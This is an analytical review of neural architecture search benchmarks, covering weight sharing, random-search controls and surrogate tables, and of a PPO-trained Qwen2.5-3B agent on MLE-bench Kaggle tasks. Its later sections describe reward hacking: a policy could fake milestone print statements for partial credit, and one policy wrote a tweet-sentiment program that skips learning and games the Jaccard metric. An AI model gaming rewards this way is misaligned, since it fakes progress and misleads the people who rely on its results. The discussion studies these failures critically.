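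Short training can also rank networks badly. Li and Talwalkar took the winners of four runs of DARTS, a method that replaces the controller with gradient descent, and trained them for 100 and then 600 epochs. The network in first place after 100 epochs was last after 600, and the eventual winner had been third. Four networks are a small sample, but the problem is general because some networks learn quickly and level off early, and short training favors them. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports a positive correlation when the gap between the short and the full training is small enough, but keeping the gap small also limits how much training time is saved.

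Searching with small networks can also change how architectures rank. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) found that rankings differed between networks of 8 and 20 cells. Searches like NASNet's depend on cells that do well in small networks also doing well in large ones.

Shared weights distorted the ranking of architectures the most. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used search spaces small enough to find the true ranking. One space held 32 recurrent cells. They trained each cell separately with ten seeds, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the resulting ranking with the one under shared weights. For image networks, they took the true results from a stored table.

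Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both evaluations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for the image networks. Ranking by shared weights therefore identified the better of two recurrent cells about half the time, and the better of two image networks about 60% of the time.

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) gives a plausible explanation. The best architecture may need weights specific to it, but when candidates share weights, training the others keeps changing them. The reward therefore measures how well a candidate works with compromise weights rather than with weights trained for it alone.

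Yu and colleagues also trained the same controllers on image networks without weight sharing, and the controllers beat random sampling by a significant margin. So in that space, reinforcement learning worked when the rewards came from real training runs. In 2018, Bender and others had found a strong correlation under weight sharing, but they trained the shared weights differently and checked only a sample of candidates.

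### Random search as a control

If the rewards are that poor, a controller trained on them should do little better than chance. The original ENAS paper appeared to show otherwise, but it tested only one random pair of image cells, which could have been unusually bad. That pair had 6.77% error, against 3.54% for the cells ENAS found.

Yu and colleagues ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO with ten seeds each. They trained each selected architecture from scratch and compared it with ten random architectures trained the same way. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures had an average validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.44% accuracy, compared with 96.79% for ENAS, 96.62% for DARTS and 96.86% for NAO.

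Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the search methods they tested significantly outperforms random sampling. This is a little too harsh, since their tests on CIFAR-10 give p-values of 0.01 for ENAS and below 0.01 for NAO. Those gains were probably real, but they were under half a percentage point, and the random networks required no search.

Li and Talwalkar's first random search method trains many architectures for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times longer, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average GPU time per candidate from about four hours to 19 minutes. The method tried over 700 architectures in nine GPU-days, and the best one had an average error of 3.03%. The best of ten training runs of that architecture reached 2.85%, compared with 2.89% in the ENAS paper. DARTS did better than either, with an average error of 2.78% in Li and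 Talwalkar's own run, which used ten GPU-days.

Their second method kept ENAS's shared weights but removed the controller. It trained the shared weights on random architectures, then used them to score thousands more at 0.8 minutes each. It reached a test error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10 and a test perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank. The Penn Treebank result was better than DARTS's 55.9, but a repeat with new seeds got 56.5.

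This can be consistent with the near-zero rank correlations. The second method chose its architectures by their shared-weight scores, but Li and Talwalkar ran each search four times and trained all four winners from scratch before choosing one. On CIFAR-10, the winners' error rates ranged from 2.83% to 3.33%, so the final choice mattered a lot. Training the winners took six GPU-days, compared with 2.7 for the search with shared weights.

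*To Share or Not To Share* (2020) also finds that the benefit of weight sharing varies between search spaces. In one of the spaces where it helped, a search with shared weights had only a 61% chance of beating random search given the same time.

### Larger spaces and better-trained shared weights

Random search does well when most candidates are good. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, notes that the best of $k$ random candidates should fall in about the top $100/k$ percent. If people have designed the search space so well that the top 5% are nearly as good as the best, 20 random tries are enough, and reinforcement learning can improve little on the result.

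In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore tested harder search spaces. They searched for ImageNet networks that run within a fixed time on a phone, and gave the search progressively more freedom. Their method, TuNAS, still uses REINFORCE and shared weights but fixes some weaknesses of ENAS. The controller doesn't learn during the first quarter of the search, so its first rewards don't come from untrained weights. Candidates also share more of their weights, because a layer in the largest space has 252 possible configurations, and if each had separate weights, each set would get only 1/252 of the training.

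A TuNAS search costs about as much as training 15 to 30 random candidates. The table gives validation accuracy on ImageNet:

| Possible architectures | Average random candidate | Best of 20 random | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $10^{21}$ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| About $10^{28}$ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| About $10^{43}$ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 76.6% |

TuNAS's advantage over random search grew from 0.9 to 2.5 points as the search space grew. As people built less of their knowledge into the space, random candidates got worse, while TuNAS held steady.

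One weakness of this comparison is that Bender and colleagues trained every random candidate for 90 epochs, without the early stopping that greatly reduced the compute Li and Talwalkar needed for random search. If early stopping saved as much compute here as it did on CIFAR-10, the same budget would cover about 250 candidates instead of 20. Bender and colleagues did train 250 random candidates in each space, and the best in each still trailed TuNAS, by 0.7, 1.6 and 1.7 points.

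## Tables and surrogate models of architecture results

Weight sharing reduced the computation needed for rewards but often ranked the candidates wrongly. Another way to save computation is to train every candidate properly once and publish the results in a table, called a tabular benchmark, where later users can look them up. Yu and colleagues took their true ranking of image networks from a tabular benchmark.

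### Looking up a training run

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large table of architectures. It covers cells with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two of the nodes are the input and the output, and each of the others applies one of three operations. There are $2^{21} \cdot 3^5$, or about 510 million, combinations of connections and operations, but many break the limits or describe the same network as another, which leaves about 423,000 distinct cells.

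Ying and colleagues trained every cell on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length, for a total of over five million training runs. They trained the short runs separately instead of taking snapshots of the long ones. The learning rate falls to zero by the end of each run, but it is still high in the middle of a long run, so accuracy at that point is a noisy estimate of final accuracy.

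A search algorithm queries the table with a cell and a number of epochs. It gets back the validation accuracy and training time of one of the three stored runs, picked at random to imitate the noise of real training. The algorithm adds the training time to a simulated clock and stops when the clock reaches a limit. A search that would occupy a TPU (Google's AI chip) for 115 days then takes only as long as the algorithm needs to choose its queries.

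Looking up a result in a table removes almost all the cost and delay of an experiment. It can also help with credit assignment, because the agent can change a single choice in a cell and look up the difference. Across the table, replacing a 3×3 filter with a 1×1 filter lowers validation accuracy by 1.16 percentage points on average.

Lookups take so little compute that researchers can also repeat a search hundreds of times. Ying and colleagues ran several search methods 500 times each. REINFORCE and the best methods all began to beat random search after about 25 cells, but REINFORCE then improved more slowly. One of the best was regularized evolution, which makes small changes to good cells and discards the oldest ones. The REINFORCE controller was just a separate set of probabilities for each choice. A recurrent controller trained with PPO, like the one that found NASNet, quickly converged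 on poor cells, though nobody tuned it for this task.

The table also allows a much larger test of whether short training runs rank networks correctly. Among the top 10% of cells, the rank correlation between results at 36 and 108 epochs is only 0.365.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a smaller table with more detail. Each cell has six connections with five options for each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells. The table has results for every cell on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and a shrunken version of ImageNet with 120 classes. It stores results after each of the 200 epochs, so a search can also simulate stopping a run early.

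REINFORCE took 0.12 seconds per search on this table and found cells with an average CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 93.85%. Random search averaged 93.70%, and the best cell in the table has 94.37%. ENAS still needed about four hours because it has to train shared weights, which a table of finished runs doesn't supply. Its cells reached only about 54%, although Dong and Yang caution that its settings may not have suited this search space.

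### When a table has paid for itself

NAS-Bench-101 took over 100 years of TPU time to build. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts it at 120 years. Ying and colleagues equate 50,000 TPU-seconds with about 25 full-length training runs, or 2,000 seconds per run. The table has therefore repaid its cost after

$$Q = \frac{C_{build}}{c_{run}} = \frac{100 \times 3.16 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}}{2{,}000 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million}$$

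full-length queries, or 1.9 million if the build took 120 years. The higher figure is probably closer. At 2,000 seconds each, the 1.27 million full-length runs alone take 80 years, and the shorter runs add 48% to that, which makes 119.

A table generally saves as much compute as it took to build once people have queried it about as many times as its builders trained a network. If NAS-Bench-201 had three runs per cell on each dataset, it would need about 47,000 queries per dataset to reach that point.

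Building a table for a single search therefore takes far more compute than it saves. Zoph and Le's original search trained 12,800 networks, which is less than 1% of the number of queries NAS-Bench-101 needs to break even. An agent training run with 12,800 attempts and 20 experiments per attempt would make 256,000 queries, so the table would break even after six or seven such runs.

Ying and colleagues estimate that their own comparison of search methods would have taken over 900 TPU-years without the table, which is several times the compute used to build it. Most of that saving is notional, because nobody would have used 900 TPU-years on the comparison. The table's main benefit was that it allowed experiments that would otherwise not have been run.

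### Fitting a model to a sample of the results

The search space of DARTS, the gradient-based search method, has more than $10^{18}$ architectures. Training each one for 2,000 seconds would take about 60 trillion years in total. A surrogate avoids this by learning from a sample. For *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained about 60,000 of these architectures on CIFAR-10 and fitted models that predict the accuracy of any other. The benchmark is known as NAS-Bench-301, though according to *Neural Architecture Search* it has since been renamed Surr-NAS-Bench-DARTS. By the rule above, it saves compute overall after about 60,000 queries.

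The choice of architectures to train matters because a search spends most of its time among good ones. Zela and colleagues picked 23,746 architectures at random and took about 26,000 more from the runs of nine search methods. They added about 1,000 from parts of the space they knew to be poor, and used roughly 10,000 others for analysis.

They then compared several kinds of model on held-out architectures. The best three were a graph neural network, which treats the cell as a diagram of nodes and connections, and two models built from many decision trees, XGBoost and LGBoost. LGBoost explained 89% of the variance in accuracy and the other two 83%. After predictions were rounded to the nearest 0.1 percentage points so that trivial differences wouldn't count, Kendall's $\tau$ between predicted and real accuracy was 0.82 for both tree models and 0.78 for the graph network. A $\tau$ of 0.82 means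 that the model puts about 91% of pairs of architectures in the right order. Ranking with shared weights got only about 60% of pairs right for Yu and colleagues' image networks, although that was in a different and much smaller space.

Good predictions on a held-out sample don't guarantee that a search will behave as it would with real training, so Zela and colleagues also ran whole searches on the surrogate and compared them with real ones. The methods improved at similar times in both and finished in nearly the same order. This remained broadly true when they trained the surrogate without the data that the method under test had collected. The comparison includes only one real run per method, because a single real run took 115 GPU-days.

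The surrogate also predicted something new, which is more convincing evidence. Earlier work had found that local search, which keeps moving to a better neighboring architecture, did badly in this space when given 11.8 GPU-days. Zela and colleagues used the surrogate to run it ten times longer with almost no compute, and it went from the worst method to one of the best. They then ran the longer search with real training and got the same result.

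### Can a prediction be more accurate than a real run?

A model fitted to many training runs can estimate a cell's performance more accurately than a single training run can, because each run is noisy. If one cell got a lucky seed, dozens of similar cells did not, so fitting all of them together mostly averages out the luck. The drawback is that the model also smooths over cells that really are unlike their neighbors.

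Zela and colleagues compared a surrogate with a single training run on NAS-Bench-101, which has three runs per cell. They fitted a graph network to the first run of every cell and used the average of the other two as the truth. The first run was off by 0.45 percentage points on average and the surrogate by 0.34. The surrogate also ranked cells better, with a $\tau$ of 0.87 against 0.83. It needed about 21,500 training cells, or 5% of the table, to beat a single run.

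The true advantage is larger than those numbers suggest, because the "truth" is itself an average of two noisy runs. If the noise in one run has variance $\sigma^2$, independent between runs, the expected squared gap between one run and the average of two others is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} = 1.5\,\sigma^2$$

Zela and colleagues measured this squared gap as $5.44 \times 10^{-5}$, so $\sigma^2$ is about $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The surrogate's squared gap was $3.02 \times 10^{-5}$, of which $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ is noise in the average. The remaining $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ is the surrogate's own error, a third of $\sigma^2$. One prediction was therefore about as accurate as the average of three real runs, with a typical error of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for a single run.

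The result was weaker in the DARTS space, where Zela and colleagues trained 500 architectures five times each. A single run was off by 0.138 points, the graph network by 0.113 and LGBoost by 0.133. XGBoost had the highest $\tau$ on the held-out architectures, but it was off by 0.151 points, more than a single run. Later models may have improved on this. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (2021) reports a surrogate for the same space that ranks architectures better than an average of four real runs does.

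Less noise can make a benchmark worse, however, because a real search has to cope with noise. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that local search beats every other method on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301 when noise is minimal, but only does about as well as Bayesian optimization (which uses a model of past results to choose the next candidate) in the standard setting. Zela and colleagues put noise back into their surrogate by fitting ten models and sampling from the spread of their predictions. But the average spread was only 0.06 points for the graph network and 0.03 for the tree models, while real runs of the same architecture varied by 0.16. Someone who used this surrogate to choose a search method could easily pick one that is too sensitive to noise.

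Some surrogates still need a little real training. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* describes one, for a set of small language models, that predicts the rest of a training run from its first three epochs. Each epoch takes about 90 seconds, so a query takes about four and a half minutes.

### Where the surrogate has little data

A surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its error on the architectures that a search will choose. A search selects architectures with high predictions, and a prediction can be high because the architecture is good or because the surrogate overestimates it.

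If 1,000 architectures are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the highest prediction will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With a million architectures, the average error rises to 1.7 points. For comparison, the best cell in NAS-Bench-101 beats a standard human design by 1.2 points. Real errors are correlated because similar architectures tend to share them. This makes extreme errors rarer, but it also means the surrogate can overrate whole families of architectures together.

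Picking the best of many noisy real runs has the same problem, but a lucky score usually drops when the architecture is trained again. A surrogate's error is the same every time. This is much worse for reinforcement learning, because a policy may return to the same kind of architecture thousands of times. Training noise would average out over those visits, but the surrogate would keep rewarding the same mistake. Sampling from ten models doesn't fix this if all ten lack data on the same kind of architecture.

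DARTS often chooses cells with many skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged, and cells made mostly of these connections perform badly. When Zela and colleagues refitted the surrogates without the DARTS data, the surrogates overestimated the performance of such cells. They still ranked these cells below most others, so a search that compared them with ordinary cells would have avoided them. The error would matter more for an algorithm that uses the size of the reward, as REINFORCE does.

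Their remedy is to include known bad architectures in the training data. They also ask users not to take gradients from the surrogate, and not to judge a search method only on a surrogate that uses the same kind of model as the method. When the surrogate is used to train an agent, it would also make sense to periodically train the architectures with the highest predicted performance and refit the surrogate on the results, since an improving policy will keep proposing architectures less like those in the old data.

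### Conclusions from two tables

Ying and colleagues had some evidence that results from their table would carry over to larger spaces. Random search and two kinds of evolution finished in the same order on the 64,500 cells with at most six nodes as on the full table. Dong and Yang likewise found that regularized evolution beat REINFORCE, which beat random search, on both tables.

Mehta, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite*, ran a much broader test, with 25 combinations of search space and dataset that included speech recognition and language modelling. They gave each of five search methods 200 evaluations per search and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 5. These are the average ranks with default settings:

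| Search method | NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | All other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| NPENAS | 2.50 | 3.87 |
| Regularized evolution | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| BANANAS | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Random search | 4.50 | 3.06 |

Local search did best on the two popular tables but slightly worse than random search on the other benchmarks. NPENAS and BANANAS, which both use a neural network to predict which architectures are good, also ranked in the opposite order there. Regularized evolution was the best overall, but it did worse than random search on three benchmarks.

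Part of this may be due to the budget, since local search in the DARTS space did well only after a long run. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. But Mehta and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared five models for predicting accuracy. One of them, NAO, had an average rank of 1.17 on the two popular tables and 4.08 on the rest.

Tuning made the problem worse. Mehta and colleagues tried 300 settings of each method on each benchmark, and the best settings for one benchmark often did badly on another. With the search methods, this sometimes happened even between two datasets in the same search space. Trying 300 settings on a table takes almost no compute, which makes it easy to fit a method to that table.

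Dong and Yang worried about a more direct form of this, because anyone can look up the best cells in their table. On CIFAR-10, a rule restricting the number of residual connections (shortcuts around a layer) could lead a search to the best cell without improving the search method. They ask users not to build in such rules. A language model could violate this request without anyone intending it, since Ying and colleagues' paper includes a diagram of their best cell and may well have been in the model's training data.

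### What a table can't hold

Every network in NAS-Bench-101 uses the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Ying and colleagues chose these settings, $H^\dagger$, to work well on average for 50 random cells. The table can therefore identify

$$A^\dagger = \arg\max_A f(A, H^\dagger)$$

where $f$ is the accuracy of architecture $A$, while a researcher would want the architecture that is best with its own best settings,

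$$A^* = \arg\max_A \max_H f(A, H)$$

To check how much sharing settings across architectures matters, Ying and colleagues used another table, which has results for every combination of architecture and settings. The rank correlation between accuracy with shared settings and accuracy with individually tuned settings was 0.92. This is reassuring, but the table covers only 144 networks, all with two layers, so it is weak evidence about larger networks.

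That other table has 432 settings for each architecture. Adding as many to NAS-Bench-101 would multiply its compute by 432, to at least 43,000 TPU-years. A surrogate would need far fewer runs, but its builders would still have to list the options in advance. Neither kind of benchmark can reward an idea that its builders left out. For example, the Muon optimizer was a new method in the NanoGPT speedrun, so no earlier table of optimizers could have included it.

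A language-model agent could still practise on a table like NAS-Bench-101 by choosing a cell, reading its accuracy and deciding what to try next. This would take little compute and give the agent real feedback on how to plan a series of experiments, which is part of research.

But choosing an architecture is a small part of what a research agent does. In the pizza example, a table could hold the scores of the word-count model and the pretrained one. It would have no entry for the script that crashed on a missing column, or for a mistake in splitting the data, because there is no limit to the programs an agent can write. A surrogate for this kind of work would have to take the code itself as input, which is why later research turned to language models as predictors.

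## A Kaggle agent trained on execution: fast programs and partial credit

An agent that learns from whole programs has to run them unless it has a table or a surrogate. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 MLE-bench tasks, and executed the programs it wrote. They changed PPO to correct for some programs finishing much sooner than others, and to give a little reward to programs that fail.

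### One program per episode

The prompt describes the competition, shows a sample of the data and lists the installed packages. The model writes a plan of three to five sentences and then a complete program, using at most 1,024 tokens for both. The pizza prompt also rules out pretrained models that need to be downloaded, so the model can't use the better approach from the invented pizza example.

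A sandbox runs the program and a grader scores its predictions. The score is the reward, with the sign flipped on tasks where a lower score is better. A program that fails completely gets a reward of −10.

In half of the episodes, the prompt also contains an earlier program and its output, with an instruction to improve the program. Yang and colleagues also tried having the model debug failed programs, but a model this small wasn't good at it.

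Training took one to three days per task on eight A100s, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. At the earlier estimate of $4.20 to $5.80 per GPU-hour, that is about $800 to $3,300 per task. Each update used a batch of 128 programs, so if each of the 100 epochs in a run was a single batch, the run covered 12,800 programs. The example run costed earlier had the same number of attempts, but up to 20 executions per attempt instead of one.

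### Fast programs fill the batch

Yang and colleagues used asynchronous training, which they argue gives fast programs too much influence. If the policy writes program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the program takes $\Delta t_x$ seconds, they estimate that $T$ seconds of training yield

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

results from it. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write a 10-second program and a 100-second one. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 50 results from the fast program and 5 from the slow one. Each result contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,\hat{A}_x$ to the update, so the fast program contributes ten times as often.

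How much harm this does depends on the advantages. In one of the paper's pizza runs, a logistic regression scored 0.64 and a slower random forest 0.65. Early in training, most programs fail and earn about −10, so the expected reward might be −9. The two programs would then have advantages of 9.64 and 9.65. Multiplying these by the number of results gives 482 for the logistic regression and 48 for the random forest, so the worse program gets ten times the reinforcement.

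Later, when nearly every program works, the expected reward lies between the two scores, so the logistic regression has a negative advantage. More frequent updates on it would then lower its probability faster, but by then the policy may no longer generate random forests.

The remedy is to multiply each result's contribution by the time the program took:

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \Delta t_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\,\hat{A}_k\right]$$

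where the average is over the results that training receives. In the example, the fast program now counts for 50 × 10 = 500 and the slow one for 5 × 100 = 500. With the pizza advantages, the totals become 4,820 and 4,825, so the better program is slightly ahead.

In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average, which keeps the updates a reasonable size. The 55 results in the example average 18.2 seconds, so the weights are 0.55 and 5.5. Weighting by duration adds noise, as does the earlier correction for data from an old policy. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 55 weighted results are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones.

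Without the weights, the average execution time of programs in the pizza run fell sharply, and the policy settled on a logistic regression that took less than a second. With the weights, the policy found slower programs such as gradient boosting (a model built from many small decision trees), which scored 0.67 in the paper's comparison, against 0.62 for logistic regression. Another pizza program from a trained policy tests 96 settings of a random forest on three splits of the data, so it trains 288 forests before the final one. It took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

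Execution times still fell during training with the weights, but less abruptly. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to good programs generally being fast. Across tasks, the weights raised the best score by an average of 3.85% over plain PPO.

### When duration is the wrong weight

The formula for $n_x$ treats the policy's probabilities as shares of machine time, but sampling doesn't normally work that way. If one machine runs whatever program the policy writes next, the two programs in the example come up equally often. They average 55 seconds, so the machine finishes about nine of each in 1,000 seconds. Weighting by duration would introduce a bias where there was none, giving the slow program ten times too much influence.

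Any real bias must come from how the system collects its results. Yang and colleagues' algorithm launches $m \cdot B$ programs and updates the policy once $B$ of them have finished. Suppose $B$ is 128, all the programs start together, half are fast, and the system discards whatever hasn't finished. With $m = 2$, the batch contains only fast programs, and no weighting can correct for the missing slow ones. With $m = 1.25$, the batch contains 80 fast programs and 48 slow ones. To correct this imbalance, a slow program should count 1.67 times as much as a fast one, but weighting by duration makes it count ten times as much.

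Their list of training settings doesn't give $m$, and the algorithm doesn't specify what happens to unfinished programs. If the system keeps them for later batches, most of the bias should disappear, since slow results still arrive eventually. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of another language model, treats the bias mainly as a problem at startup, when only short attempts have finished. Its remedy is to collect several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, then fill each batch with attempts of many lengths.

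Yang and colleagues prove that their weighted update points in the right direction on average, but the proof assumes that programs appear in inverse proportion to their duration, and that assumption is in doubt. The proof also leaves out the bias from time limits. A slow program that hits the limit never gets the score it would have earned, and weighting by duration can't recover that score.

The 3.85% gain is some evidence that the weights help, although it has no error estimate. It doesn't show that the weights are the right size, because weights that were much too large would also push the policy towards slow programs, which could raise scores wherever slow programs are better.

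The weights are meant to stop speed from affecting what the policy learns. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and penalizes time spent.

### Print statements as milestones

A weak model rarely writes a program that works. If one program in 128 produces a valid submission, a batch of 128 has a 37% chance of containing none. When every failure gets a reward of −10, the policy learns almost nothing from such a batch. Even when a batch contains one valid program, the other 127 all get the same reward.

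Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for getting further. Before a program runs, a separate copy of the original Qwen2.5-3B adds print statements to it. This copy is frozen, meaning that training never changes its parameters. It can add up to seven lines, which report that the program has:

- imported its packages
- loaded the data
- defined a model
- computed a training loss
- finished training
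- computed a test loss
- predicted the test labels

After the run, a simple text search counts how many of these lines appear in the output. A failed program that reached $m$ milestones earns

$$r = -10 + 0.1\,m$$

which is at most −9.3. A valid submission earns its real score, usually between −1 and 1, and nothing for milestones.

In one published example, the frozen model added five lines to a random forest program for the pizza task, because that program never computes a loss. If the program had then crashed while saving its predictions, its reward would have been −9.5.

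Partial credit takes very little extra computing, because the frozen model only has to write out each program once more and there are no additional experiments. However, the frozen model could break a working program by copying it incorrectly, and that error would lower the policy's reward.

The trained policy must not write the print statements itself, because it could print all seven lines without opening the dataset and collect the full 0.7. This is much easier than writing a program that trains a model, and PPO would reinforce it. The frozen copy doesn't learn from rewards, so training doesn't push it towards false reports, and its instructions are to add each line only after the program has performed the step.

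Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully close the loophole. The text search doesn't identify who wrote a line, so the policy could still learn to print "trained model" itself. They limit the damage by keeping the credit small. Faking every milestone gives a reward of −9.3, while a working program for the pizza task gets about 0.6. A policy that already produces some working programs therefore has little reason to fake milestones, but one that never does could still gain from it.

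While failures are common, the large gap between the rewards for failure and success means that the policy mostly learns to submit something valid and learns very little about which valid program is better. For example, if four programs earn rewards of −10, −9.3, 0.60 and 0.66, normalizing them as GRPO does gives advantages of −1.07, −0.93, 0.99 and 1.00, so the two valid programs are barely distinguished. PPO uses a predicted reward instead of the group's average, but the differences between programs keep the same proportions.

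On one task, a valid submission can receive a lower reward than a program that fails at once. The LMSYS Chatbot Arena competition involves predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, and its metric is log loss, which has no upper limit. The untrained Qwen model averaged a log loss of 11.48 when it ran inside an agent program. With the sign flipped, that would be a reward of −11.48, which is below the reward for immediate failure. Yang and colleagues also tried rescaling the rewards to a range such as 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference.

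Partial credit raised the best scores by an average of 22.06% over plain PPO, much more than the duration weights did. Some of this gain probably comes from runs that would otherwise never have produced a valid program. On a task about plant diseases, one run never produced one, and such failures were more common without partial credit.

The milestones measure how far a program got, but every word of the plan and code still receives the same advantage. For an essay-scoring task, one trained policy planned to use a transformer from `timm`, a library of image models. Its code instead computed word frequencies and fitted 1,000 boosted trees. The program scored 0.73, so the update would reinforce the irrelevant plan along with the code that worked.

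### A program that skipped learning

Partial credit helps less against programs that run successfully without learning anything. In the tweet sentiment competition, the task is to pick out the phrase that gives a tweet its positive or negative sentiment. The metric is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

One agent settled on a program that never opens the training data. For each test tweet, the program uses its own copy of the Jaccard formula to look for the single word most similar to the whole tweet. Each word matches only itself in the tweet, so all the words get the same similarity, and the program always returns the first one.

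Yang and colleagues describe this as exploiting the metric. The program exploits it poorly, since the first word of a tweet is often the wrong answer. But it runs without errors, and its output sometimes overlaps with the right phrase, so it earns slightly more than zero. That is a high reward compared with what the policy's other programs earn, because most of them crash.

They blame limited feedback and propose partial credit as the remedy, but rewarding milestones doesn't lower this program's reward. It produces a valid submission, so it receives its real score whether or not it trained a model. Failed attempts at learning still receive at most −9.3, so milestones don't make them competitive with it either. Partial credit can help only indirectly, by getting the policy to write working machine learning programs sooner, since those score higher. In the main results, the best programs on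 this task scored 0.596.

### Scores against larger models

The comparison models ran inside AIDE, a program that asks a language model for many solutions, arranges them in a tree so that it can refine promising ones, and keeps the best. Yang and colleagues took most of these baseline scores from the original MLE-bench runs. The table shows eight of the 12 tasks, with averages over three runs:

| Task | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Qwen2.5-3B after training |
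|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Tweet sentiment phrases | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.951 |
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Identifying horror authors | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Matching patent phrases | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
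| Plant diseases | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

Yang and colleagues report that the trained model was best on 8 of the 12 tasks, though by the scores in their table it was best on 7. That count compares it with Llama 3.1 405B and a GPT-4o agent that ran for 100 hours. The trained model won on 9 tasks against GPT-4o run in three different agent programs for 24 hours.

It lost to Claude on the last three tasks in the table, which involve text or images. Pretrained models help a lot on such tasks, so a ban on downloading them may partly explain the losses.

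The average gain over Claude was 22%. Claude had no valid score on one task, and counting that task as zero gives 21.7%, which rounds to the reported figure. But an average of percentage changes across different metrics is hard to interpret. Cutting a log loss from 0.436 to 0.124 counts as a 72% gain, while raising the pizza score from 0.627 to 0.663 counts as 6%.

Some of the gain also comes from runs in which Claude failed. On the December 2021 task, Claude's average of 0.645 has a standard error of 0.315, which three runs could produce if two scored about 0.96 and one scored almost nothing. The trained model's 0.951 counts as a 47% gain, although it is probably slightly worse than Claude's two successful runs. Greater reliability is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the trained model writes better programs.

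A single task has even more influence on another of their ablations. Asking the model to improve earlier programs in half of the episodes raised scores by 8% on average. Leaf species, where the log loss fell from 0.469 to 0.124, accounts for three quarters of the total improvement across tasks. Without leaf species, the average gain is about 2%. The 0.469 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.244.

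### Best of 128, chosen by the grader

Each of the trained model's scores is the best from 128 sampled programs. When Yang and colleagues sampled only eight, the best pizza score fell from 0.663 to 0.621, just below Claude's 0.627. Sampling 256 instead of 128 made no difference.

The way the final solution is selected is a bigger problem than the number of attempts. Yang and colleagues graded all 128 programs and reported the highest score, but AIDE has to choose its final solution using its own validation scores, because MLE-bench doesn't reveal test scores during an attempt. The number of attempts isn't unfair in itself, since Claude with AIDE tried an average of 317 solutions on the pizza task.

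The same grader appears to have supplied the rewards during training. If so, the policy got feedback from the test labels on thousands of programs, while Claude got none. A short program can't memorize many labels, but training could still favour settings that happen to suit that test set. Rewarding the policy on one part of the held-out data and reporting scores on another would have avoided this.

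The computing was also unequal, with at least 192 A100-hours for the trained model and 24 hours on one A10 for a standard MLE-bench attempt. These figures leave out the computing behind Claude's answers, which is hard to estimate. Yang and colleagues claim only that the small model wins when it has enough compute, and on many tasks Claude was well ahead at first. However, more time didn't help the prompted agents much. GPT-4o scored 0.645 on the pizza task after 24 hours and 0.638 after 100.

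All the comparison models date from 2024. The leading MLE-bench agents have improved a lot since then, so these results don't show whether a trained 3-billion-parameter model could beat a current agent.

### A separate policy for each competition

Yang and colleagues chose the 12 tasks because the base model could produce at least one valid submission for each in 128 tries. They wanted training to have something to reinforce, and they wanted to study machine learning rather than basic coding. The results therefore don't cover tasks where the base model always fails, which is where sparse rewards do the most harm.

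Yang and colleagues also trained a new policy for each task from the same starting point. They leave to future work training one agent on several tasks and testing whether its skills carry over to new ones. Without an agent whose skills carry over, the $800 to $3,300 buys good programs for only one competition, and the next costs as much again.

Used this way, reinforcement learning is a search method, much like the controllers in neural architecture search. The natural control is also the same, which is to sample as many programs from the untrained model as the training run used and keep the best. The closest comparison Yang and colleagues report is the untrained model run with AIDE for 24 hours, which scored worse on all 12 tasks but also used far less computing.

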